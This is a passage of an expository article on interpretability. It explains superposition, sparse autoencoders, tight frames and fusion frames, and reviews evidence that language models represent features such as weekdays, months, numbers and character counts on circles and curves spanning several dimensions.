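# Fusion frames and subspace packings as descriptions of multi-dimensional features in neural activations

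## Features as directions and as subspaces

Fusion frames and subspace packings describe how subspaces, such as lines and planes through the origin, fit together inside a larger space. A fusion frame is a set of weighted subspaces that together span the whole space, and a packing is an arrangement that keeps subspaces far apart. Both extend frame theory, which deals with sets of vectors that outnumber the dimensions of their space. They interest interpretability researchers, who study what trained neural networks represent internally, because a network appears to represent many more features than it has dimensions, and some of those features may take up more than one dimension each.

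### Activations and features

A neural network processes its input in layers. At each layer, it computes a list of $d$ numbers for each position in the input (a word or part of a word in a language model). This list is called the *activation*, and it is a point in a $d$-dimensional activation space. In a large model, $d$ is in the thousands.

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) treats a feature as a function from texts to numbers, such as how positive the sentiment is or whether the text is about dogs. The property does not depend on any network, though the way its value is stored does.

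The most common answer is the *linear representation hypothesis*. Each feature $i$ has a fixed direction $w_i$ in activation space, and the activation is the sum of those directions, each scaled by the value $f_i$ of its feature:

$$x = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_n w_n .$$

Whether a text is about dogs is a complicated function of its letters. The network has to compute that function first, and only the last step, adding the result along a direction, is linear. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) motivated the hypothesis with word embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to words. The vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", gives the vector for "queen", as one would expect if gender and royalty each had a direction.

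### Superposition

A $d$-dimensional space has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly needs many more features than that. *Superposition* is the proposed way out: the network stores more than $d$ features by letting their directions overlap. The price is *interference*. If every $w_i$ has length 1, reading feature $i$ by taking the inner product of $x$ with $w_i$ gives

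$$\langle w_i, x\rangle = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j \,\langle w_i, w_j\rangle ,$$

so every other active feature leaks into the reading in proportion to its overlap. If only a few features are active on any one input, most terms of the sum are zero and the leak stays small.

Elhage and colleagues showed this trade-off by training tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them, with a ReLU at the end (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero). When the features were active most of the time, the networks kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, the networks stored more of them, in directions that were not all at right angles.

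An even smaller case can be calculated exactly. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) store two on-off features, each active independently with probability $p$, in a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. A ReLU applied to $h$ and to $-h$ reads both features correctly unless both are active together, which happens with probability $p^2$. The best linear readout explains only half the variance of each feature, however small $p$ becomes. The number of features that fit therefore depends on how they are read. Garg and colleagues showed that when at most $s$ of $n$ features are active, a width $d$ of order $s^2 \log n$ is enough for one fixed linear map to read them all approximately, and they proved that nearly this much is necessary. With nonlinear methods, order $s \log(n/s)$ is enough. In either case, for a fixed $s$, the number of features can grow exponentially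 with $d$.

Superposition is a property of feature directions, but it is easily confused with a property of neurons, the individual coordinates of the activation. Shi and colleagues adopt the formal definition from *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), which requires that the feature directions overlap and that some readout recovers the feature values to a set accuracy. If two features lie on perpendicular neuron axes and both are rotated together by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the features are not in superposition because their directions are still perpendicular.

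The distinction matters for a dispute that began in late 2026. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the classic examples of neurons with several unrelated functions, and traces those in one much-studied image model to problems with its architecture. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons in language models contribute to the output and found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. These results remove much of the evidence for superposition that came from neurons that seemed to have several functions. They are less relevant to the residual stream, the running vector that every layer of a language model reads from and adds to, because none of its coordinates has a special status. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition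 in transformer MLP neurons*, similarly expects superposition-type compression in the residual stream but not among the neurons.

If directions overlap, and nobody knows them in advance, someone has to estimate them from data. The standard tool is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small second network trained on a large collection of activations. It computes a long list of coefficients $z_i(x)$ from each activation, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activation as

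$$\hat{x} = \sum_i z_i(x)\, w_i ,$$

leaving out constant offsets. Training adjusts the directions $w_i$ and the rule for the coefficients so that $\hat{x}$ comes close to $x$, while a penalty or a hard cap keeps few coefficients active. The researcher chooses how many directions the dictionary has. Shi and colleagues cite one with 16 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and one with 34 million for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, of which about 12 million ever switched on. Those figures are sizes of dictionaries. They do not count the model's features, since several entries can cover the same one.

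### Frames, tight frames and the Welch bound

How should $n$ directions share $d$ dimensions? A *frame* is a set of vectors $w_1, \dots, w_n$ that spans the space, usually with $n > d$. Spanning is a weak demand. The vectors $(1,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ form a frame for the plane, but they cover the horizontal direction twice as heavily as the vertical one. In a *tight frame* the coverage is equal everywhere:

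$$\sum_{i=1}^n w_i w_i^\top = A\, I_d ,$$

where $I_d$ is the identity matrix and the number $A$ is the *frame bound*. For vectors of length 1, comparing the traces of the two sides gives $A = n/d$. A tight frame also makes reconstruction painless. As Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, point out, any $x$ equals $\frac{1}{A}\sum_i \langle x, w_i\rangle w_i$, just as with perpendicular axes apart from the factor $1/A$.

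The standard small example puts three unit vectors in the plane at 120 degrees to each other:

$$w_1 = (1, 0), \quad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

The squares of the first coordinates add up to $1 + \frac14 + \frac14 = \frac32$, and the squares of the second add up to $0 + \frac34 + \frac34 = \frac32$. The cross terms cancel, so the frame is tight with $A = 3/2$. Any two of the vectors have inner product $-\frac12$, so their overlap is $1/2$ in absolute value.

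The arrangement stores three nonnegative features well unless too many are active at once. If only feature 1 is active, with value $t$, the three inner products are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$, and a ReLU sets the two false readings to zero. If all three features are equally active, the vectors cancel and the activation is zero, the same as for an empty input. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate the collision by assigning one vector each to red, green and blue. A dark red with values $(\frac13, 0, 0)$ and a salmon with values $(1, \frac23, \frac23)$ then map to the same point in the plane. If at most two of the three primaries can be active at once, every point represents a single colour.

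No three unit vectors in the plane can do better than a worst overlap of $1/2$. The general limit follows from a short counting argument. Put all the inner products $\langle w_i, w_j\rangle$ in an $n \times n$ table. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues sum to $n$, and at most $d$ of them differ from zero. The sum of their squares is then at least $n^2/d$, and that sum equals the sum of the squared entries. Taking away the $n$ ones on the diagonal leaves

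$$\sum_{i \neq j} \langle w_i, w_j\rangle^2 \;\geq\; \frac{n(n-d)}{d},$$

with equality exactly when the frame is tight. The largest squared overlap cannot be smaller than the average over the $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs, which gives the *Welch bound*:

$$\max_{i\neq j} |\langle w_i, w_j\rangle| \;\geq\; \sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}} .$$

For $n = 3$ and $d = 2$, the right-hand side is $\sqrt{1/4} = 1/2$, so the three vectors attain it. Only an *equiangular tight frame*, a tight frame whose overlaps are all equal in size, can attain it.

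A frame can be tight without its vectors being well separated. The vectors $(1,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(0,1)$ form a tight frame with $A = 2$, but each direction is shared by two features. Five vectors pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon also form a tight frame, and the lines they span are as far apart as five lines in a plane can be. Their largest overlap is still about 0.81, above the Welch bound of 0.61 for $n=5$ and $d=2$, because five lines in a plane cannot all meet at equal angles.

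### From one direction to a subspace

So far, each feature has had one number and one direction. Suppose a network places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle, as some language models appear to do. Monday is at $(1, 0)$, and the day $j$ days after Monday is at $(\cos\frac{2\pi j}{7}, \sin\frac{2\pi j}{7})$. One number, the angle, is enough to identify a day, but the circle does not lie along a single direction. If we keep only the first coordinate, Tuesday and Sunday coincide, since both have the value 0.62. Spreading the days along a line from Monday to Sunday would keep them distinct, but would put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends even though they are neighbours.

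The *intrinsic dimension* of a shape is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, which is 1 for a circle. Its *span dimension* is the dimension of the smallest linear subspace that contains it, which is 2 for a circle centred at the origin. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a helix, a one-dimensional curve that spans three dimensions, and a more contorted curve can span many more. A low intrinsic dimension therefore does not guarantee a small subspace. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) assume separately that the subspace is small.

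With that assumption in place, the subspace takes over as the unit. Let there be $G$ subspaces, each of dimension $b$, with $b$ much smaller than $d$. For subspace $g$, let $D_g$ be a $d \times b$ matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning it, and let $S$ be the set of the $s$ subspaces active on the present input. The activation is

$$x = \sum_{g \in S} D_g z_g + \varepsilon, \qquad |S| = s ,$$

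where $z_g$ is a list of $b$ coordinates and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Each term $D_g z_g$ is a point in its own subspace. In a text about a Tuesday in March, one term might be a point in a weekday plane and another a point in a month plane, with $b = 2$ and $s = 2$. The matrix $P_g = D_g D_g^\top$ is the perpendicular projection onto subspace $g$.

Set $b = 1$ and the earlier picture returns. Each $D_g$ shrinks to one unit vector $w_g$, each $z_g$ to one number, and the sum becomes $\sum_{g \in S} z_g w_g$, the equation of the linear representation hypothesis with all but $s$ of its coefficients at zero. A sparse autoencoder is the matching dictionary. (Many of them also forbid negative coefficients, which leaves each feature half a line, a ray.)

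For larger $b$, the length of $z_g$ gives the strength of an active feature, and its direction within the block gives the feature's value. The individual columns of $D_g$ have no meaning on their own, because rotating them within their subspace, and rotating $z_g$ to match, leaves the contribution $D_g z_g$ unchanged. The rotation also preserves the subspace, and therefore $P_g$.

Superposition also applies to multi-dimensional features. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, say it occurs when the span dimensions of all the features add up to more than $d$, which means $Gb > d$ for $G$ blocks of equal dimension $b$. A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold 2,048 mutually perpendicular planes, so a network that used 10,000 planes would have to let them overlap. The limit on features active together is far looser, because $s$ active blocks need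 only satisfy $sb \leq d$ to be able to stay independent of one another. Twenty active planes, for example, need only 40 dimensions.

Both groups treat the equation as a hypothesis precise enough to build methods on, without asserting that real activations obey it exactly. It leaves two claims open. The *subspace claim* is that features occupy subspaces, so that a feature like the weekday fills several dimensions that belong together, and treating them as unrelated directions loses information. The *arrangement claim* is that these subspaces are optimally arranged in the sense of frame theory, either covering activation space evenly or keeping the closest pair as far apart as the dimensions allow.

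The subspace claim can be true even if the arrangement claim is false. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) assume few active subspaces and little overlap between any two, but their model doesn't require any further assumption about how the whole set covers the space. Accurate reading doesn't require an even arrangement either, at least for single directions. Garg and colleagues constructed codes in which the directions of different features are highly correlated, yet a linear map still reads every value accurately. The vector used to read each feature only needs to be nearly perpendicular to the directions that store the others.

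Toy models give mixed evidence for the arrangement claim. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that networks trained on independent, equally frequent features sometimes learn something close to an equiangular tight frame, while Shi and colleagues describe correlated features settling into clusters and cycles. Features of real text are certainly correlated, which gives some reason to doubt the arrangement claim before looking at any trained model. Evidence for this claim is also harder to get than evidence for the subspace claim, which one carefully studied circle can support for that feature, because the arrangement claim concerns the angles among all $G$ subspaces at once.

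## Evidence that some features need more than one dimension

Finding a circle in the activations does not settle the subspace claim, because a circle is easy to rewrite in terms of single directions. If $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the weekday plane, a day at angle $\theta$ contributes

$$\cos\theta\; u + \sin\theta\; v ,$$

and the linear representation hypothesis allows exactly this, with one feature of value $\cos\theta$ and another of value $\sin\theta$. Seven overlapping directions, one for each day, would also do. The dispute is over which description best matches how the values vary in text and how the network uses them.

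### The case for single directions

In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah makes the best case for keeping directions as the basic unit. Olah argues that the linear representation hypothesis, as usually stated, combines two claims: that features are one-dimensional, and that they behave linearly. Linear behaviour means that the vectors of features present together add up, and that a feature's vector is multiplied by a larger number when the feature is more intense. A circular feature can satisfy both conditions. Olah considers linear behaviour the deeper claim, since most interpretability work could adapt to multi-dimensional features with little change but would have to start again if features did not add and scale in this way.

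Scaling also restricts the possible shapes. If Tuesday can be more or less intense, its point on the circle must extend into a ray from the origin, as must every other point. Each ray has a fixed meaning, so it is a one-dimensional feature. A researcher who tests for Tuesday, or adds a Tuesday vector to change the output, needs only that ray, so the many successful experiments of this kind are compatible with circles. On this account, a circle is a continuous, infinite collection of one-dimensional features, none of them privileged. Olah suggests that continuity would favour treating the collection as one feature, for example if a network placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday.

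### Irreducible features

Olah was responding to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), in which Engels, Michaud and colleagues agree that their features are linear in the adding-and-scaling sense. They reject only the claim that one dimension is always enough, and they propose a test for whether a feature needs more.

Let $f$ be a feature that assigns a list of numbers to each input on which it is active. The feature is *reducible* if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits them into two groups, $q$ and $r$, whose joint distribution over inputs has either of two forms. It is *separable* if

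$$p(q, r) = p(q)\,p(r),$$

so that knowing $q$ gives no information about $r$. Engels and colleagues give the latitude and longitude of a place as an example. It is a *mixture* if

$$p(q, r) = w\,p_1(q)\,\delta(r) + (1-w)\,p_2(q, r), \qquad 0 < w < 1,$$

where $\delta(r)$ puts all its probability at $r = 0$ and the two parts never overlap. Some of the time, in other words, the feature stays inside a lower-dimensional piece. Dog breeds would form a mixture if each breed had its own direction and only one could be active. A feature is *irreducible* if no rotation and shift produces either form.

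The seven weekdays, treated as equally likely, lie on a circle. If the first coordinate is 0.62, the day is Tuesday or Sunday, so the second coordinate must be 0.78 or −0.78. The two coordinates are uncorrelated, but each carries information about the other however the axes are rotated, so the feature is not separable. Under a strict reading of the mixture condition, however, the seven points do form a mixture, because a straight line through any two of them contains two sevenths of the probability.

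Real activations scatter around such points and rarely satisfy either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure degrees of reducibility instead. Their *separability index* is the smallest mutual information between the two groups over all rotations,

$$S(f) = \min I(q; r),$$

which is zero for a separable feature. For the seven ideal weekdays it is about 1.95 bits. Their *mixture index* is the largest share of active inputs that fits inside a thin flat band,

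$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; \Pr\!\left( |v \cdot f + c| < \epsilon \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,[(v \cdot f + c)^2]} \right).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the value Engels and colleagues used, no band holds more than two of the seven weekdays, so $M_\epsilon$ is 0.29. An irreducible feature should have a high $S$ and a low $M_\epsilon$. They estimate $S$ by trying 1,000 rotation angles and $M_\epsilon$ by gradient descent, and both procedures work only on two-dimensional point clouds. As Engels and colleagues point out, both indices describe how a feature's values are distributed in text, not how the network uses them.

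### Circles for days, months and years

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find candidate multi-dimensional features without deciding in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of single directions, which tends to cover a plane with many similar directions, so they grouped dictionary entries by cosine similarity. For each group, they reconstructed the activations using only that group's entries and examined the resulting points. They used existing dictionaries for GPT-2 and trained their own for layers 8, 16 and 24 of Mistral 7B.

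In GPT-2 they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century, each in the right order. In Mistral they found circles for the days and the months. They picked out the GPT-2 circles by eye, then checked them against the indices. Among 1,000 groups ranked by the product of $S$ and $1 - M_\epsilon$, the days came 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th. When the indices were combined another way, the ranks were 8, 105 and 12, so the rank for months depends a good deal on the formula.

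The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components (directions ranked by variance). The first component tracked intensity, and the circle's radius varied with it, so the whole shape resembled a cone, as Olah's scaling condition would predict.

Engels and colleagues found only three circles among 1,000 groups and did not know why. They may have failed to interpret other high-scoring groups, most multi-dimensional features may have more than two dimensions, the grouping method may miss some, or there may be few to find.

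### Why text produces circles

Word statistics alone can arrange the months in a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from how often two words appear near each other. For two months, this frequency depends almost entirely on how many months apart they are, a property known as *translation symmetry*.

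Word embedding models learn from nothing but such counts. Roughly speaking, they form a table with the entry $\log\big(P_{ij}/(P_i P_j)\big)$ for words $i$ and $j$, where $P_{ij}$ is the probability of seeing both words together and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities. The coordinates of the words are the leading eigenvectors of the table, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. Under translation symmetry, the entry for months $i$ and $j$ is a function $C(i-j)$ of their interval around the year, and $C(m) = C(-m)$. Multiplying the table by a cosine wave then returns the same wave:

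$$\sum_{j=1}^{12} C(i-j)\cos\frac{2\pi k j}{12} = \lambda_k \cos\frac{2\pi k i}{12}, \qquad \lambda_k = \sum_{m=1}^{12} C(m)\cos\frac{2\pi k m}{12} .$$

The matching sine wave has the same eigenvalue. If months co-occur less as the interval between them grows, the pair with $k = 1$ dominates once the average is removed, and month $i$ is at $\sqrt{\lambda_1}\,(\cos\frac{2\pi i}{12}, \sin\frac{2\pi i}{12})$ up to a constant. The months therefore lie roughly on a circle, with smaller ripples from the higher values of $k$.

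This derivation weakens the case for describing a circle as two separate linear features. The cosine and the sine share an eigenvalue, so the statistics determine the plane they span, but any rotated pair of axes in that plane is an equally good choice. The labels "cosine feature" and "sine feature" would therefore be arbitrary.

The predicted shapes closely match word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of a large language model. When Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months occur together, the circle of months persisted at moderate embedding dimensions, because the time of year also affects the co-occurrence of many other words. Years have a beginning and an end, so they lie on an open rippled curve. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory from cycles to other symmetries. It recovers the month circle and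 accounts for a spherical arrangement of celestial objects in language models, a shape that needs at least three dimensions.

Word embeddings contain the same circles, even though they are fixed vectors and do not compute anything. A circle in a language model is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it, and interventions are needed to show that it does.

### Moving a day around its circle

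Engels and colleagues looked for such use of the circles in two tasks. The prompts asked, for example, which day is two days from Monday or which month is four months from January. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Meta's Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143 correctly. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right, about what random guessing would give, even though it has both the weekday and month circles.

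They took activations at the prompt position of the starting day or month and fitted a plane in which the days or months lay as nearly as possible on a unit circle. They then replaced the starting value's position in the plane with the ideal position of a different value, and set everything outside the plane to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as strongly as copying the whole activation from a prompt with the other value. It was usually more effective than copying the first five principal components.

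The plane found through Mistral's dictionary also worked, although nobody had fitted the dictionary to these tasks. The measure was the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the target answer, which is negative when the target scores higher. At layer 8, this difference averaged −2.01 with the dictionary's plane and −2.58 with a plane fitted to the task. At layer 6, the same two layer-8 planes gave averages of −2.32 and 0.03, so the dictionary's plane transferred far better.

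These interventions show that the plane contains enough information to determine the answer. But they overwrite both coordinates at once, so they would work just as well on two separate features in the same plane. Engels and colleagues ran another experiment on Mistral that distinguishes these possibilities better. They placed the activation at 21 radii and 100 angles, on and off the circle, and recorded the favoured answer. The answer depended mainly on the angle. If a network uses the angle, the effect of changing one coordinate depends on the value of the other. Lowering the first coordinate from 0.62 to −0.22 turns Tuesday into Wednesday when the second is 0.78, but turns Sunday into Saturday when it is −0.78. The same change moves the day forward in one case and back in the other, which is hard to explain with two features that have separate meanings.

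The sweep cannot rule out seven one-dimensional features, one per day. If the network took the inner product of the activation with each of seven evenly spaced directions and chose the largest, the result would also depend only on the angle. Meaningful positions between the days favour a single feature, and this is the continuity that Olah had asked for. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and projected the activations onto the weekday plane. The early versions lay towards the previous day and the late versions towards the next. This supports a continuous circle, though a blend of a strong Monday feature and a weak Tuesday feature would produce the same position. The experiment also didn't test whether the model uses these intermediate positions.

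Later steering experiments found more shapes but leave the same ambiguity. Dalili and Mahdavi moved activations around the day and month rings in Mistral, which changed its calendar predictions, and found that movement along a curve for age favoured "senior" over "child". Bhalla and colleagues plotted activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B for prompts that varied one quantity at a time. Ages, temperatures and days formed curves, while colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it and lightness as a further dimension. When they moved activations from the average position for one value to the average position for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the probabilities of the related words changed smoothly. Fading out a Wednesday direction while fading in a Thursday direction would have the same effect. The result is more informative when other values lie between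 the two end points, as with temperatures, because two unrelated directions would not explain why the intermediate values appear in order.

### Numbers on a helix

Numbers might seem the most natural candidates for a single direction, since they already lie on a line. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a line in the activations for numbers from 0 to 99, but they also found strong repeating patterns. They model the activation for a number $a$ as a linear map applied to

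$$\Big(a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\Big)_{T = 2,\,5,\,10,\,100},$$

that is, one linear coordinate and four circles. A line and one circle would make an ordinary helix, so they call the full shape a generalised helix. It describes GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, three open models of roughly the same size.

One experiment tested whether the models use this structure by running a prompt with the wrong first number and replacing the activation at that number with the helix's approximation of the activation for the right number. The table gives the average gain in the correct answer's score at the best layer. For comparison, it includes the gains from substituting the real activation, its first nine principal components, the circles without the line, and a polynomial with nine terms.

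| Task | Helix | Circles only | Nine components | Polynomial | Real activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 | 8.34 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 | 7.45 |
| $a / 5$, rounded down | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 5.48 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 | 7.86 |
| $a \bmod 2$ | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 | 6.70 |

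For addition and subtraction, the helix does better than the nine principal components that capture the most variance, and more than twice as well as the polynomial. A straight line is the simplest polynomial, so a line alone would fit the activations no better than the polynomial does. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to numbers in a random order, it had no such effect, which suggests that its success is not due merely to flexibility. The principal components do better in division, multiplication and solving for $x$, so the helix probably leaves out something that those tasks need.

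It is less clear whether the helix is one feature or several. If all numbers from 0 to 99 are equally likely, the remainder after division by 2 is independent of the remainder after division by 5, so the combination of the helix's period-2 and period-5 parts is separable under the definition of Engels and colleagues. Adding the period-10 circle removes this separability, because a number's position on that circle determines both remainders. The evidence is stronger for treating each circle with a period above 2 as a feature than for treating the whole helix as one nine-dimensional feature.

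### Counting characters in a line

The clearest argument that a network needs the extra dimensions comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text wrapped to a fixed width. The model has to track the number of characters in the current line, compare it with the width of earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits.

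Accurate linear prediction is poor evidence that a feature is one-dimensional. After the first layers, a linear probe predicts the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, but the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. A linear probe can succeed on such a curve by combining several of its coordinates, as Karkada and colleagues also found for historical years.

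When Gurnee and colleagues removed the curve's six-dimensional subspace, the model's predictions got substantially worse only where the next token was a line break. In one prompt, replacing the position within this subspace with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

They give two reasons why one dimension would not do. One is resolution. On a line, 150 distinguishable counts need either very long vectors or very small gaps, while a curve in several dimensions can separate them at similar lengths. The other reason is the comparison with the line width. If the count $c$ and the width $k$ were single numbers along fixed directions, the inner product used by an attention head (a component that selects earlier positions to read from) would contain their product $ck$, which grows with both and does not peak when the line is nearly full. On a circle, the head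 can rotate one position before comparing. For a count at angle $\alpha$ and a width at angle $\beta$,

$$(\cos\alpha, \sin\alpha)\cdot\big(\cos(\beta-\delta), \sin(\beta-\delta)\big) = \cos(\alpha - \beta + \delta),$$

which is largest when the count falls short of the width by the fixed amount $\delta$. Claude's curve is more complicated than a circle, but several of its heads work in this way with different offsets. Before the rotation, the cosine similarity between matching count and width vectors is at most about 0.25. Inside one of these heads it comes close to 1, at counts slightly below the width.

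Even Claude's character count can be described workably with single directions. Gurnee and colleagues found ten dictionary features that each respond to a range of counts, and combining the two or three active at any moment closely reproduces the curve. They regard the ten directions and the single curved feature as equivalent descriptions for this task. The directions are easier to discover, while the curve makes the rotation visible and leaves fewer pieces to explain. The choice is largely a matter of simplicity, and no intervention so far has distinguished between them.

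### Circles that a network reads but does not add with

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) showed that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked for the month six months after August, it computes $6 + 8 = 14$ with the same machinery it uses for ordinary sums, and later converts 14 to February. So although moving a day around its circle changes the answer, this does not mean that the network does its arithmetic by rotating the circle.

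They traced the calculation by searching for subspaces whose contents they could swap between prompts with predictable results. The model combines the starting month and the interval in layer 18, at the last position of the prompt. A circle of months is present at the word "August" throughout, but a circle for the answer appears at the last position only in layers 22 to 25, well after the model has computed the sum. Swapping the relevant subspace from "6+8=" into a month question made the model answer February about as reliably as it normally answers month questions. The reverse swap, from a month question into an addition prompt, produced the sum, or the sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases and never produced a month.

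The sum itself still occupies planes. On month, weekday and hour questions, Feucht and colleagues found circles in layer 18 with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 20, although periods of 12, 7 and 24 might seem more natural. In that layer, 28 neurons, or 0.2% of the total, do most of the addition, and switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. These neurons fall into groups by period, and the groups write to perpendicular directions, which supports treating each period as its own feature. However, steering the answer through these planes required enlarging the circles tenfold, which suggests that other parts of the activation also affect the result.

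The result from Feucht and colleagues narrows the claim by Engels and colleagues that circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. The two sets of results are compatible, because the interventions by Engels and colleagues changed the starting day or month, which a model has to read before it can convert it to a number. However, Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, and Mistral may do the addition differently.

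Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, used the base-10 circles as a training target. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to bring its activations for the starting month and the interval closer to ideal circles, without training it on the correct answers. Accuracy on month questions with sums up to 96 rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, compared with 71.9% for ordinary fine-tuning on the answers. They did the same with a helix for character counts. The average error in placing line breaks fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 for ordinary fine-tuning.

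But when Todd and colleagues copied only the improved circles into the original model, accuracy on the month questions reached just 37.3%. They recovered most of the gain by copying the 16 directions in which the fine-tuned and original activations differed most. Training on the circles had evidently changed something useful outside the planes they had identified, so those planes do not contain everything the model needs to answer the question.

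## Fusion frames and what tightness means for activations

Circles and curves are evidence about the subspace claim for one feature at a time. The arrangement claim is about all the subspaces together, so testing it requires a measure of how they jointly cover activation space. Fusion frames provide such a measure. Casazza and Kutyniok, in *Fusion Frames*, first called them "frames of subspaces" and developed them to build large frames from smaller ones. A typical use is a sensor network in which each cluster of sensors measures part of a signal and a central station combines the parts.

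### The definition and the operator

Take $G$ subspaces with projections $P_g$, and give each a weight $w_g$, which here is a positive number and not a direction. They form a fusion frame if there are constants $0 < A \leq B$ such that

$$A\,\|x\|^2 \;\leq\; \sum_{g=1}^G w_g^2\, \|P_g x\|^2 \;\leq\; B\,\|x\|^2 \qquad \text{for every } x .$$

The vector $P_g x$ is the part of $x$ that lies in subspace $g$, so the middle expression is the weighted sum of the squared lengths of these parts. The lower bound rules out any direction orthogonal to every subspace. In a finite-dimensional space, it holds exactly when the subspaces together span the space.

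The *fusion frame operator* puts the same information into one $d \times d$ matrix:

$$S = \sum_{g=1}^G w_g^2\, P_g .$$

Since $\|P_g x\|^2 = x^\top P_g x$, the middle expression equals $x^\top S x$. The best possible $A$ and $B$ are therefore the smallest and largest eigenvalues of $S$. The fusion frame is tight when these are equal, which means $S = A\,I_d$. Comparing traces gives $A = \frac{1}{d}\sum_g w_g^2\, b$, or $Gb/d$ when all weights are 1.

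As with ordinary frames, tightness makes it easier to reconstruct $x$ from its projections $P_g x$. In general $x = S^{-1}\sum_g w_g^2 P_g x$, which requires inverting $S$, but for a tight fusion frame the inverse is just division by $A$. Casazza and Kutyniok also give a method that repeatedly corrects an estimate of $x$ instead of inverting $S$. Each step multiplies the bound on the error by $(B-A)/(B+A)$, which is $1/3$ when $B = 2A$ and zero when the fusion frame is tight.

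### Local bases

Every fusion frame contains an ordinary frame. To see this, place the bases $D_g$, each multiplied by its weight, side by side in one $d \times Gb$ matrix:

$$F = \big[\, w_1 D_1,\; w_2 D_2,\; \dots,\; w_G D_G \,\big], \qquad F F^\top = \sum_g w_g^2\, D_g D_g^\top = S .$$

The $Gb$ columns therefore have the same frame operator and bounds as the subspaces. *The structure of minimizers of the frame potential on fusion frames* (2008) uses this fact for weighted subspaces. In *Spectral Tetris Fusion Frame Constructions*, Casazza, Fickus and colleagues use it in reverse. They build an ordinary frame that splits into groups of mutually perpendicular vectors, and take the span of each group as a subspace.

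Rotating a basis within its subspace doesn't change $P_g$, so it doesn't change $S$ either. Two dictionaries that describe the weekday plane with different pairs of axes therefore have the same $S$.

The operator also does not show which columns belong together. If we split every plane into two perpendicular lines and keep the weights, $S$ stays the same, so a collection of 10,000 planes is tight exactly when the corresponding 20,000 lines are. Finding that a dictionary is tight therefore does not support the subspace claim.

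*A Survey of Fusion Frames in Hilbert Spaces* (2023) is largely about how fusion frames, which are built from subspaces, differ from ordinary frames of vectors. For example, applying $S^{-1}$ to each vector of an ordinary frame gives a second frame that reconstructs any vector from its coefficients in the first. But for fusion frames, Aceska and Kaczanowski (2022) note in *Cross-Frame Potential* that $S^{-1}P_g$ need not be a perpendicular projection, so it does not directly give a second fusion frame.

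### Two examples in three dimensions

The three coordinate planes of three-dimensional space, with weights of 1, have the projections

$$P_{xy} = \mathrm{diag}(1,1,0), \quad P_{xz} = \mathrm{diag}(1,0,1), \quad P_{yz} = \mathrm{diag}(0,1,1),$$

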